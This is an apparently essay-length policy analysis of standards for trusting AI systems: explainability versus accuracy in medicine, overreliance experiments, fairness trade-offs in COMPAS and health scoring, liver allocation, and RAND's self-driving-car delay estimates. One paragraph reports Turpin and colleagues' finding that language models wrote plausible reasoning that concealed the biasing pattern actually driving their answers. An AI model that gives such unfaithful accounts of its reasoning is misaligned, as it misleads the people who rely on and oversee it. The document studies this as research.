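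An invented example shows how the less accurate system could lead to more correct decisions. Doctors working alone are right about 80% of cases, an interpretable model about 90% and a black box about 95%. The doctors follow the interpretable model in nine cases out of ten and the black box in only half. In the remaining cases, they rely on their own judgement. If the cases in which they follow the advice are no easier than the others, they will be right 89% of the time with the interpretable model and 87.5% with the black box.

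The result reverses if doctors follow the black box in more than 60% of cases, which training or experience with the system might achieve. So the argument shows that hospitals should measure the accuracy of the decisions doctors make with a model's advice, but not that they should prefer interpretable models. Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accuracy, but they do not want to ban black boxes. Their point also barely applies to Hinton's AI surgeon, which performs the operation itself, so there is no doctor to ignore its advice.

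Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, makes a broader argument of the same kind. He assumes for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but points out that the law usually puts a person between the AI and the outcome. In one experiment he describes, participants who judged without help whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

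People can also rely on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They spent less time on each candidate, apparently because the more accurate system gave them less reason to pay attention. A committee that compared only the two systems' accuracy would have bought the one that led to worse assessments.

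These experiments show that people oversee AI badly, but not that explanations would make them do it well. Buijsman admits that the most common kinds of explanation, such as scores for the importance of each input, have produced little or no improvement. He notes that they also did not help participants predict what the system would do next, and infers that these methods do not really explain anything. He may be right, but that leaves regulators with no effective explanations to require, because developers cannot yet supply the kinds that might work.

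Buijsman therefore stops short of a strict requirement. If an opaque system leads to better final results despite all these problems, he sees no outcome-based objection to it. He recommends giving AI tasks that let a person make and explain the final decision without referring to the model's output:

- **Sepsis:** software suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results.
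- **Breast screening:** in a Swedish study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and a warning from either led to further examination. This detected more cancers and took less work than the usual two radiologists.
- **Insurance:** software pays straightforward claims automatically and passes the rest to an employee, who never sees a recommendation. Only a person can reject a claim, and that person can give reasons.

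The insurance arrangement is less safe if a hospital copies it. When the software wrongly pays a claim, the company loses money but the claimant isn't harmed. If software wrongly clears a patient and no doctor looks at the scan, the patient is harmed and may not find out until the disease has spread. A hospital that lets software clear patients without a doctor therefore needs to re-examine a random sample of the cleared scans.

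### Whether explanations help people to catch errors

If a standard requires explanations as a safeguard against automation bias, those explanations should help people notice when a system is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who had to find the cause of patients' breathing failure. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. Deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations. Heat maps should have revealed that these models were relying on irrelevant features, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, and the difference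 between the two falls could have been due to chance.

Later evidence on heat maps is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of its 51 studies. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The second gain was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the heat map last, so that gain would also include any benefit from looking at the scan again.

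Other studies in the review found that clinicians or laypeople liked explanations and trusted systems that provided them. This is weak evidence for requiring explanations in a safety standard, and could even be a reason for caution, because an explanation that increases trust equally in right and wrong outputs makes automation bias worse. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same problem. Its participants received only correct advice, so anything that persuaded them to accept it would have improved their accuracy.

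A better test includes faulty advice or faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test that a hospital could copy. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose so that they no longer made medical sense, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians are as confident with nonsensical reasons as with real ones, the explanations are not helping them check the dose.

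Buijsman cites two studies in which participants accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were designed to make the answers easier to check. This suggests that a standard should require explanations of that kind. If software reports a broken wrist and marks the fracture line, a doctor can look at the line and see whether the bone is broken. If it reports pneumonia and colours half a lung red, she still has to read the whole image herself.

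Language models can explain their own answers in fluent prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases with no help, with a model's diagnosis alone, with a list of alternative diagnoses, or with the model's step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, but each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Written steps may help because a doctor can compare each one with the image, much as she can check a fracture marked on it.

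Explanations can also impress people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links seeing a model's written reasoning with viewing the model as humanlike and superior in knowledge, and with deferring to it. The reasoning also may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. A doctor can use a model's written reasoning as an argument to check, but an investigator should not treat it as a record of what happened inside the model.

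Buijsman describes another experiment, by Nicolas Spatola, in which participants solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation. Those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy fell. A hospital would not see this difference if it tested a new tool for a month while the tool was working well. The test would have to include some wrong outputs.

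### What the public chooses

Most people want explanations, but many will give them up for accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury's 18 members spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question, then voted on three imaginary systems in four settings: stroke diagnosis, kidney transplant matching, recruitment and criminal justice.

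| System the jurors preferred, of 36 votes | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as a human expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than a human expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two medical settings, nearly everyone chose the system that could not explain its decisions. A stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. One group of jurors compared a successful kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. In the other settings, jurors gave more weight to an explanation because it could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias. A rejected applicant, for example, can use a reason to prepare for the next interview.

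Babic, Gerke and colleagues think fairness requires an interpretable model when a hospital rations dialysis machines. Donated kidneys are also scarce, yet 33 of 36 jurors preferred accuracy in the kidney vote. They may have thought mainly of the patient who gets a kidney, as the lottery comparison suggests, although a patient who is passed over has more reason to want an explanation. The jurors may also have seen a wasted kidney as a loss to everyone on the waiting list, which is a reasonable argument for accuracy even from the point of view of those refused one.

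Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in seven studies with 2,475 participants. Representative samples in the United States and Britain rated the importance of being able to understand various AI systems at about 3.7 out of 5 on average. Participants cared more about understanding a system when the stakes were high and when it distributed something scarce. But they also favoured accuracy under these conditions when they had to choose between the two.

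This is not a contradiction, because people facing a serious decision want everything about it to be better, and on a rating scale they can ask for an explanation without giving anything up. Surveys that ask only whether AI should be explainable therefore overstate support for requiring explanations when doing so would make the AI less accurate.

Neither set of results settles Hinton's question. The researchers told the jurors how accurate each system was, and the jurors had no reason to wonder whether it would be less accurate in their own hospital. Their votes are good evidence that patients care more about being cured than about knowing how. Patients with that priority could still want an explanation if it is the best available evidence that the claimed cure rate is accurate.

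In Nussberger and colleagues' first study, participants considered explainability roughly as important in a system that only advised a person as in one that decided by itself. This finding is a poor guide for regulators. An advisory system's explanation has an extra practical use, because the person can read it before deciding whether to follow the advice.

### Who needs the explanation, and for what

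A general requirement that AI be "explainable" is too vague, because an explanation that helps an engineer may mean nothing to a patient. Da Silva (2023) makes this one of his objections to strict requirements in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. An assessor can instead ask who needs the explanation, what decision it will help them make, and whether another check would serve as well.

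| Who needs it | The decision | What might serve as well |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or certifier | Whether the system has learned a dangerous rule | Trials at other hospitals, for some faults |
| A clinician | Whether to follow this output | A separate reading of the scan or a further test |
| A patient | Whether to consent | Success rates, risks, alternatives, and what the system is designed to achieve |
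| Someone who has been refused | Whether and how to object | A new decision by a person who gives reasons |
| An accident investigator | What to change | Full records, and repeated runs of the same case with altered inputs |

The certifier has the strongest claim to an explanation, because an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the asthma rule. Explaining a model to a certifier also sacrifices the least accuracy, since a certifier can use slow, technical methods that would be useless at a bedside. A regulator should require this kind of inspection wherever earlier treatment decisions may have shaped the data, as they did for the pneumonia patients.

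A standard should require evidence that explanations given to clinicians help them reject wrong outputs. If an explanation does not help, the developer should remove it or find another check. Penda's AI Consult already gives written advice that a clinician can compare with what she knows about the patient. The test would be to put some bad advice into practice cases and count how often clinicians accept it.

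*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) warns that black boxes could bring back paternalism, in which doctors tell patients what to do and expect them to comply. Suppose software recommends surgery for prostate cancer because its designers trained it to maximise survival, but the patient cares more about avoiding incontinence. He needs to know what the software was trained to maximise and how the alternatives compare. His doctor can tell him this without knowing how the network processed his scan, and an explanation of the network's weights would not help him choose.

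A person who wants to contest a decision often needs the reasons for it. Buijsman points out that someone may accept all the facts in a case and still reject the conclusion drawn from them, and that access to the data and the error rate does not help them challenge that conclusion. Da Silva responds to the related argument that people are owed reasons for decisions about their vital interests. He thinks the state instead owes them a reason for permitting the system, which independent review of its safety and accuracy can provide. This answer is persuasive for a diagnostic tool, because the patient and the hospital both want the correct result. It is weaker for bail, because a defendant who learns that the software is accurate on average still cannot show why it is wrong about him. If he can't get the reasons for the software's score, a judge who has not seen the score should decide the case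 and give her own reasons.

Hinton's AI surgeon needs less explanation than any of these, because nobody has to decide during the operation whether to follow its advice, and the patient can consent based on its results. The hospital should still ask a certifier to check for hidden dependence on particular equipment or patients, and should record the surgeon's failures there from the first operation. If the 90% cure rate holds, forbidding the surgeon because it cannot explain itself would be a false rejection.

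## How much fairness to require before use

Hinton's AI surgeon cures 90% of patients overall, but it might cure 95% of men and only 85% of women. Group fairness requires some measure of a system's performance to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups of people. A regulator who wants group fairness must first choose the measure, because software that performs equally for two groups by one measure usually performs unequally by another.

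### Equal error rates and equal meaning

Most disputes involve two measures. The first, equal error rates, requires the software to miss the same share of people with a disease in every group (the false negative rate) and to wrongly flag the same share of people without it (the false positive rate). The second, equal meaning, requires a warning to indicate the same risk whoever receives it. If 80% of the men the software flags are ill, 80% of the women it flags should be too.

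Both seem reasonable, but they conflict when a disease is more common in one group. In this invented example, software screens 1,000 patients over 60, half of whom have the disease, and 1,000 younger patients, a fifth of whom have it.

| Invented figures | Over 60 | Under 60, equal error rates | Under 60, equal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
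| Healthy patients flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 80% | 50% | 80% |

With equal error rates, an older patient who gets a warning has an 80% chance of being ill and a younger one only a 50% chance, because the younger group has more healthy people who can get false alarms. If the developer then improves the software so that it wrongly flags only 40 of the younger patients, a warning means an 80% chance of illness in both groups. Healthy older patients are then four times as likely as healthy younger ones to get a false alarm, so the software would fail a test of equal error rates, even though the improvement harmed nobody.

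Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the condition, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who have the condition. For each person in the group, the software produces *p* × (1 − FNR) correct warnings and (1 − *p*) × FPR false ones on average. The ratio of false to correct warnings is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

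FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different *p*, they must have different false positive rates.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considered three requirements. The first, calibration, is that a score of 30% means a 30% risk in each group. The second is that people who have the condition receive the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who don't have it do too. A score can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. It can come close to meeting them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the condition is nearly as common in one group as in the other.

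Requiring fairness by every measure rules out every imperfect predictor wherever the groups differ in their underlying rate of illness or reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this result applies equally to human decision-makers. Doctors or judges who estimate risk would fail the same standard, so a regulator who rejected the software on these grounds and relied on people instead would still not get the required fairness.

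*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) recommends treating each fairness measure as protection against a particular harm rather than as a definition of fairness. A regulator can then identify the most harmful mistake in a given use and compare how often each group suffers it. In cancer screening this is usually a missed tumour, so the share of tumours missed in each group matters more than whether a warning is exactly as likely to be correct for everyone.

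### What the COMPAS figures show

The COMPAS figures that Baecker shows in his slides come from the American news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters checked whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended in the two years after COMPAS scored them. These are the results in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "higher risk" means a medium or high score:

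| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Baecker's slides contain only the first two rows, which show unequal error rates. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on the third, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same for both groups. Both sides could be right because 51% of the black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. With these rates, and a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both groups, Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap in false positive rates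 would therefore remain even if COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups.

Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at a higher cutoff. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's dataset had raised its overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%. The mistake changed the predictive values but hardly affected the error rates, because each error rate covers only people who reoffended or only people who didn't.

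More seriously, ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them again, because nobody has a record of every crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. COMPAS could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate the danger from black defendants, which no comparison based only on arrest records would reveal.

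The fairness measure that should matter depends on how a court uses the score. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that a test that looks fair to judges can look very different to defendants, especially those it wrongly labels as future criminals. Chouldechova shows that if high scores bring harsher penalties, unequal false positive rates mean that black people who would not reoffend can expect harsher treatment than white people who would not. If the score decides who gets help finding work, a false alarm does a defendant little harm, and wrongly denying someone help because of a low score is the more serious mistake. A regulator could reasonably allow courts to use COMPAS to offer help finding work but not to set penalties.

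A high COMPAS score also indicated a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men. ProPublica found that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A standard should require such a correction, since it would make the scores more accurate for women without making them less accurate for men.

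### A system that helps everyone unequally

Other gaps are harder to remove. In an invented example, 100 urban and 100 rural patients would die of a disease each year without a new diagnostic system. The system works better on urban patients.

| Option (invented figures) | Urban deaths | Rural deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The system as it is | 60 | 80 | 140 |
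| The system after levelling down | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| A different system, which harms rural patients | 60 | 110 | 170 |

If a regulator blocks the system until the gap closes, 60 more people die each year, including 20 of the rural patients the rule was supposed to protect. The developer could instead reach equality by making the system worse for urban patients, which is called levelling down. Then 20 more urban patients would die each year, without any more rural patients being saved.

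Going by the COMPAS data, the county could level down by rating about 320 more of the white defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 45%, but no black defendant would be better off.

A developer who instructs a program to minimise the gap between groups may make results worse for the better-served group without noticing, though few people would propose this openly. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued that researchers who enforce equality often achieve it this way, or by making results worse for everyone, and don't take the measurements needed to justify it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains that they would replace equality with a minimum that the system must reach in every group. For example, screening software might have to find at least 90%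 of tumours in urban patients and in rural patients. If it fell short in one group, the developer would have to improve it for that group.

A fixed minimum can be too strict where existing care is poor. Software that finds 85% of rural tumours would fail this test, even if the doctors who now examine rural patients find only 70%.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines a demand for equality with a separate baseline for each group, which prevents levelling down only if the baselines are strict enough. If the rule only requires that no more than 100 urban patients die, the number who would die without the system, the developer can still level down by letting urban deaths rise from 60 to 80. To prevent that, the urban baseline has to be 60 deaths, the level the system has already been shown to achieve. The developer can then close the gap only by improving the system for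 rural patients.

Averages can also mislead a regulator who sets a minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* describes a group whose average is above what a person needs to survive, even though 95% of its members have slightly too little and the other 5% have far more than they need. The regulator should count the people who receive adequate care rather than average the quality of care.

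### When one group is worse off

The last system in the table reduces total deaths by 30 but kills ten more rural patients a year. Rural patients have a much stronger objection to this system than to the first, because some of them die who would have lived without it. The first system helped them, though less than it helped others. The size of the gap doesn't capture this difference, since it shows only that the last system is more unequal. If rural patients have not agreed to the added risk, the regulator should not treat gains in the city as making up for it.

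The regulator also has the better option of approving the system only for urban patients. Total deaths then fall to 160, ten fewer than if doctors use it for everyone. The choice is harder when nobody can tell in advance which patients the system will harm.

Passenger airbags in American cars offer a precedent. Early ones inflated with great force because federal rules required them to protect an unbelted adult man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash. Braver and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1997 that the bags had cut deaths among front-seat passengers in frontal crashes by 18%, but that the risk of death among children under ten had gone up by 34%.

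The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration kept the airbags and tried to remove the danger to children. It required warning labels and urged parents to put children in the back seat. In 1997 it let manufacturers reduce the force of the bags and allowed some owners, such as those who had to carry a child in front, to have an off switch. In 2000 it issued a rule, phased in over several years, that required crash tests with dummies the size of children and small women. For a small child in the front seat, the bag now has to stay off or inflate gently enough not to cause serious injury.

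Keeping the airbags was reasonable because more adults would have died under a ban. But children died while the regulator worked out its response, and they could not read the warning labels or choose where they sat. The original rule contributed to these deaths because it required testing protection only for a man of average size. Tests with child-sized dummies could have exposed the danger before the airbags went on sale, and would have cost little compared with redesigning them later. Developers of medical AI should likewise have to report results before approval for children and any other group whose bodies or records differ from those in the main test.

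Regulators should not require proof of safety for every possible group. Suppose a regulator tests 20 groups separately, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, a system that harms nobody has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Dividing patients by two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups gives 40 groups, which raises the chance to 87%. Proving that the system is safe for each group would be harder still, because some groups would contain only a handful of patients. It makes more sense to test a few groups, chosen in advance because there is a reason to expect trouble, such as different anatomy or very little training data, and to monitor the others once the system is in use.

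### Why a gap can still matter when everyone gains

Unequal benefits can widen an existing injustice. Suppose a rural and an urban group of patients are the same size, but the rural patients start with worse care, so 150 of them die each year compared with 100 urban patients. A system then reduces the deaths to 135 rural patients and 60 urban ones. Both groups gain, but rural patients go from being 1.5 times as likely to die as urban patients to 2.25 times as likely.

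Someone who cares only about how many people live will see nothing wrong with this. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* gives a reason to look further. No system distributes benefits perfectly, and comparing groups can show whether the errors fall systematically on one of them. In its example, a biased teacher gives a C to every student from a small group who deserves a B. The class average hardly changes, so only a comparison between groups reveals the bias.

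On this view, a gap is a reason to investigate, and lowering everyone else's grades would do nothing about the teacher. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* also accepts that a minimum may sometimes be enough. If at least 90% of every group gets adequate treatment and one group reaches 100%, the paper accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether the difference is a sign of injustice or does not matter.

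A relative loss can also turn into an absolute one. Once the system reads most scans well, the hospital may employ fewer radiologists, including those rural patients depended on. Rural deaths could then rise above 150, even though the trial correctly showed that adding the system to the existing service reduced them. A regulator should therefore ask whether the hospital intends to keep that service.

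Another worry is that nobody will close the gap once the system is on sale. Idan, Celi and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented intelligence should be good for medicine*, write that medicine has always failed to deal with health disparities and that AI is about to make them permanent. The claim about AI is a prediction, not a finding, but it fits developers' incentives. Before approval, a developer may need better data on rural patients to sell anything. After approval, the same data may cost more than the extra sales are worth.

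The first system in the table shows how much refusal would have to achieve for this worry to justify it. Blocking the system for a year would lead to 60 more deaths. Closing the gap completely would reduce rural deaths to 60 a year, saving 20 lives annually. So if a year's refusal made the developer close the gap, the gap would have to be closed for three more years than it otherwise would be just to make up for the lives lost. That is possible if the gap would otherwise be permanent, but there are usually other ways to put pressure on a developer.

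*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* considers systems that doctors use only for the groups in which they work well. It takes historic injustice seriously but argues that, at least in the cases it examines, other measures address it better than withholding the system from everyone. Hospitals, it says, should tell patients what the developers don't yet know, offer extra services to the groups left out, and urgently collect data from them. It also calls for regulation and, where necessary, public money to keep the delay for those groups as short as possible. Without such support, a promise to collect the data later would do little to answer Idan and colleagues.

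### Finding the cause of a gap

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., *Science*, 2019) describes the best-known example of a gap that developers could largely remove. American hospitals were using scores from a commercial program to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

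The program did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the American health system spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated black patients as needing less help. Patients with the same score cost much the same in both groups, so the program would have passed a test of equal meaning that checked scores against bills, but failed one that checked them against illness.

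Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had had the same chance of qualifying, black patients would have made up 47% of those who qualified automatically, rather than 18%. They then worked with the manufacturer to make the tool predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Hospitals could keep the tool, and reducing the bias didn't require making it less accurate for white patients. Extra care was scarce, however, so some white patients would have lost places to sicker black patients. This differs from levelling down because someone still benefits from each place.

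Gaps can also come from a lack of data. *Building Equitable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes programs that look for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Many developers train them mainly on photographs of fair-skinned people, so the programs may do worse on dark skin. More photographs of dark skin should help. According to a summary of research by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, standard fairness methods can also help in such cases by countering a model's tendency to improve performance on the majority at the expense of smaller groups.

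But according to the summary, the task itself is sometimes harder in one group. Breast tumours, for example, are harder to see on an X-ray of dense tissue. If a developer has already made the most of the available data, those methods can equalise performance only by making it worse for the better-served group. A woman with dense breasts needs a different kind of scan, and withholding the software until it reads her X-ray as well as everyone else's would not give her one. A regulator should therefore require developers to find out why a gap exists before it decides whether they must close it.

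### Whether fairness survives a move to another hospital

Closing a gap between patient groups in one hospital may not close it in another. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues showed in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that models trained on large collections of chest X-rays were more likely to report nothing wrong in ill patients who were women, black, Hispanic, or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. This error matters most here because patients whom the software wrongly clears may wait longer for treatment.

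*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) investigated one possible cause. Models can detect a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray, and some seem to use these traits as a shortcut to a diagnosis. The researchers could make the models both accurate and fair on data like the training data, but the fairness often disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. The models that were fairest at other hospitals tended to be those that encoded the least information about patients' race, sex and age, and they were not always the fairest on the original data.

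Newer models have not solved the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, using five image collections from several countries. The models missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than qualified radiologists did, and the problem was worst for people in more than one of these groups, such as black women. Radiologists make unequal errors too, but a hospital that replaced them with these models could give some patients worse care than before.

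A certificate of fairness from the developer's own hospital is therefore weak evidence that the software will be fair at another. The buyer can run the software on stored X-rays from its own patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, and compare how often it misses disease in the groups that concern the buyer most. If a small hospital has too few such cases, it could combine its results with those of similar hospitals. Testing this way is less work than a new trial and would not delay patients' care. The hospital should repeat the check when it changes its scanners, just as it should recheck accuracy.

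### When one group's gain is another's loss

In all of these examples except Obermeyer's, a developer can improve results for one group without taking anything from another. That isn't possible with donated organs, because a liver given to a young patient can't go to an older patient on the same list. A regulator therefore cannot object to redistribution by arguing that it helps nobody.

Since 2018 Britain has offered many of its donated livers according to the Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how many of the next five years a patient would live with a transplant and without one, and the liver goes to the patient with the largest difference. In an invented example, a man of 30 would live for 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, and a man of 65 would live for 2 without and 4.4 with. The older man gets the liver because he gains 2.4 years and the younger man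 gains only 1.1. Over their whole lives, however, the transplant might give the younger man 30 more years and the older man 12.

Patients and doctors have criticised the score for making it very difficult for younger people to reach the top of the list, however ill they are. Attia and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024 that the scheme had moved livers from younger patients to older ones, but had also evened out death rates on the waiting list across ages and reduced deaths on the list in the short term. The more equal death rates made the system fairer by one measure, but the shift of livers made it less fair by another, because people who had already had long lives gained at the expense of people who had not.

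More transparency would not settle this dispute, because the formula is already public and anyone can understand the five-year limit at issue. Babic and colleagues say the important question in organ allocation generally is whether people can justify the resulting distribution. They imagine a simple, fully open formula that lowers patients' chances of a transplant if they drive a red sports car, and point out that understanding it would make people trust it less.

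Abolishing the score because of its effect on the young would bring back the old arrangement, with more deaths on the waiting list. Changing the target is a better remedy, as it was for Obermeyer and colleagues. The score could count 10 or 15 years of survival instead of five, though predictions that far ahead are less reliable and older patients would lose some of the livers they now receive. Before adopting any target, the health service should publish how many livers each age group would gain or lose, so that patients can object to it.

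## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of trusting too early

Every condition in a trust standard takes time to check, and people whom the system would have saved may die in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to count such deaths for self-driving cars. Kalra had already worked out, with Paddock, how far these cars would have to drive to prove their safety.

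### RAND's estimate for self-driving cars

Kalra and Groves compared three policies in 500 scenarios. One lets self-driving cars go on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other two wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

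RAND compares two scenarios for self-driving cars. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than today's human drivers go on sale in 2020 and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. Many buyers are sceptical, and the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of the miles Americans drive. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale only in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years. RAND estimates that the cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070 in the first scenario and 580,000 in the second, so waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths.

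These scenarios are not forecasts. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that its model does not predict how fast people will adopt self-driving cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user enters those figures and others, such as the growth in travel, and the model calculates the deaths in each year with and without the cars. Agreement among 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all rely on the same model.

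A simplified version with invented round numbers shows where the result comes from. The lives saved in a year are roughly the deaths that would otherwise occur, multiplied by the cars' share of miles and by their safety advantage. Suppose 40,000 Americans would otherwise die each year, the cars' share grows by two percentage points a year up to 80%, and their safety advantage rises steadily from 10% in 2020 to 90% in 2035. In 2025 the cars drive 10% of miles and are 37% safer, so they save about 1,500 lives. In 2065 they save 28,800. Only 7% of the lives saved by 2070 are saved in the first 15 years. Early release does so well mainly because people start replacing their old cars sooner, and many more people are in very safe cars by the 2040s and 2050s.

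In the simplified version, early release has 1.9 times the benefit of waiting. This is about the same as RAND's ratio, so we can use the simplified version to see which assumptions matter.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Lives saved, 2020–2070 |
|---|---|
| Early release in 2020 | 840,000 |
| Early release, but the cars are at first 10% more dangerous than human drivers | 834,000 |
| Early release, but the cars do not improve until 2040 | 736,000 |
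| Early release, then a ban from 2025 to 2040 after a crash, and slow uptake afterwards | 327,000 |
| Release in 2040, when the cars are 90% safer | 432,000 |
| Release in 2035, because testing alone has made the cars 90% safer by then | 576,000 |

### Testing RAND's assumptions

A regulator could not confirm a 10% improvement before release. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than 2,000 years for a fleet of 100 cars. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had passed such a threshold.

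In the simplified model, being wrong about the 10% makes little difference, because few people have the cars in the first years. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so cars that gained two percentage points of that annually would cover 51 billion miles within two years. If they were 10% more dangerous than human drivers and not improving, about 160 more people would die before the regulator had enough evidence to withdraw them. That is few beside the hundreds of thousands who could gain, but some of the 160 would be pedestrians who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Keeping the number that low also depends on the regulator acting on the evidence. Cars that stayed 10% more dangerous and kept spreading would cause 96,000 additional deaths by 2070.

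RAND's second assumption, that wide use speeds improvement, looks weaker than it did in 2017. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting might do about as well as early release if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but considered this implausible. Waymo has since achieved its good injury record in 127 million miles, less than Americans drive in half an hour, which suggests that a company can make a car much safer with a small fleet. But in the table, waiting until 2035 for a car perfected by testing still saves fewer lives than early release, because drivers begin to switch 15 years later.

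Public reaction matters most. If a crash led to a 15-year ban and lasting distrust, early release would save fewer lives than waiting until 2040. With these invented figures, waiting would be the better choice only if the chance of such a backlash were above about 80%. A milder reaction could also slow sales, since few Americans in a survey by Shariff and colleagues were willing to ride in a car only 10% safer than the average driver.

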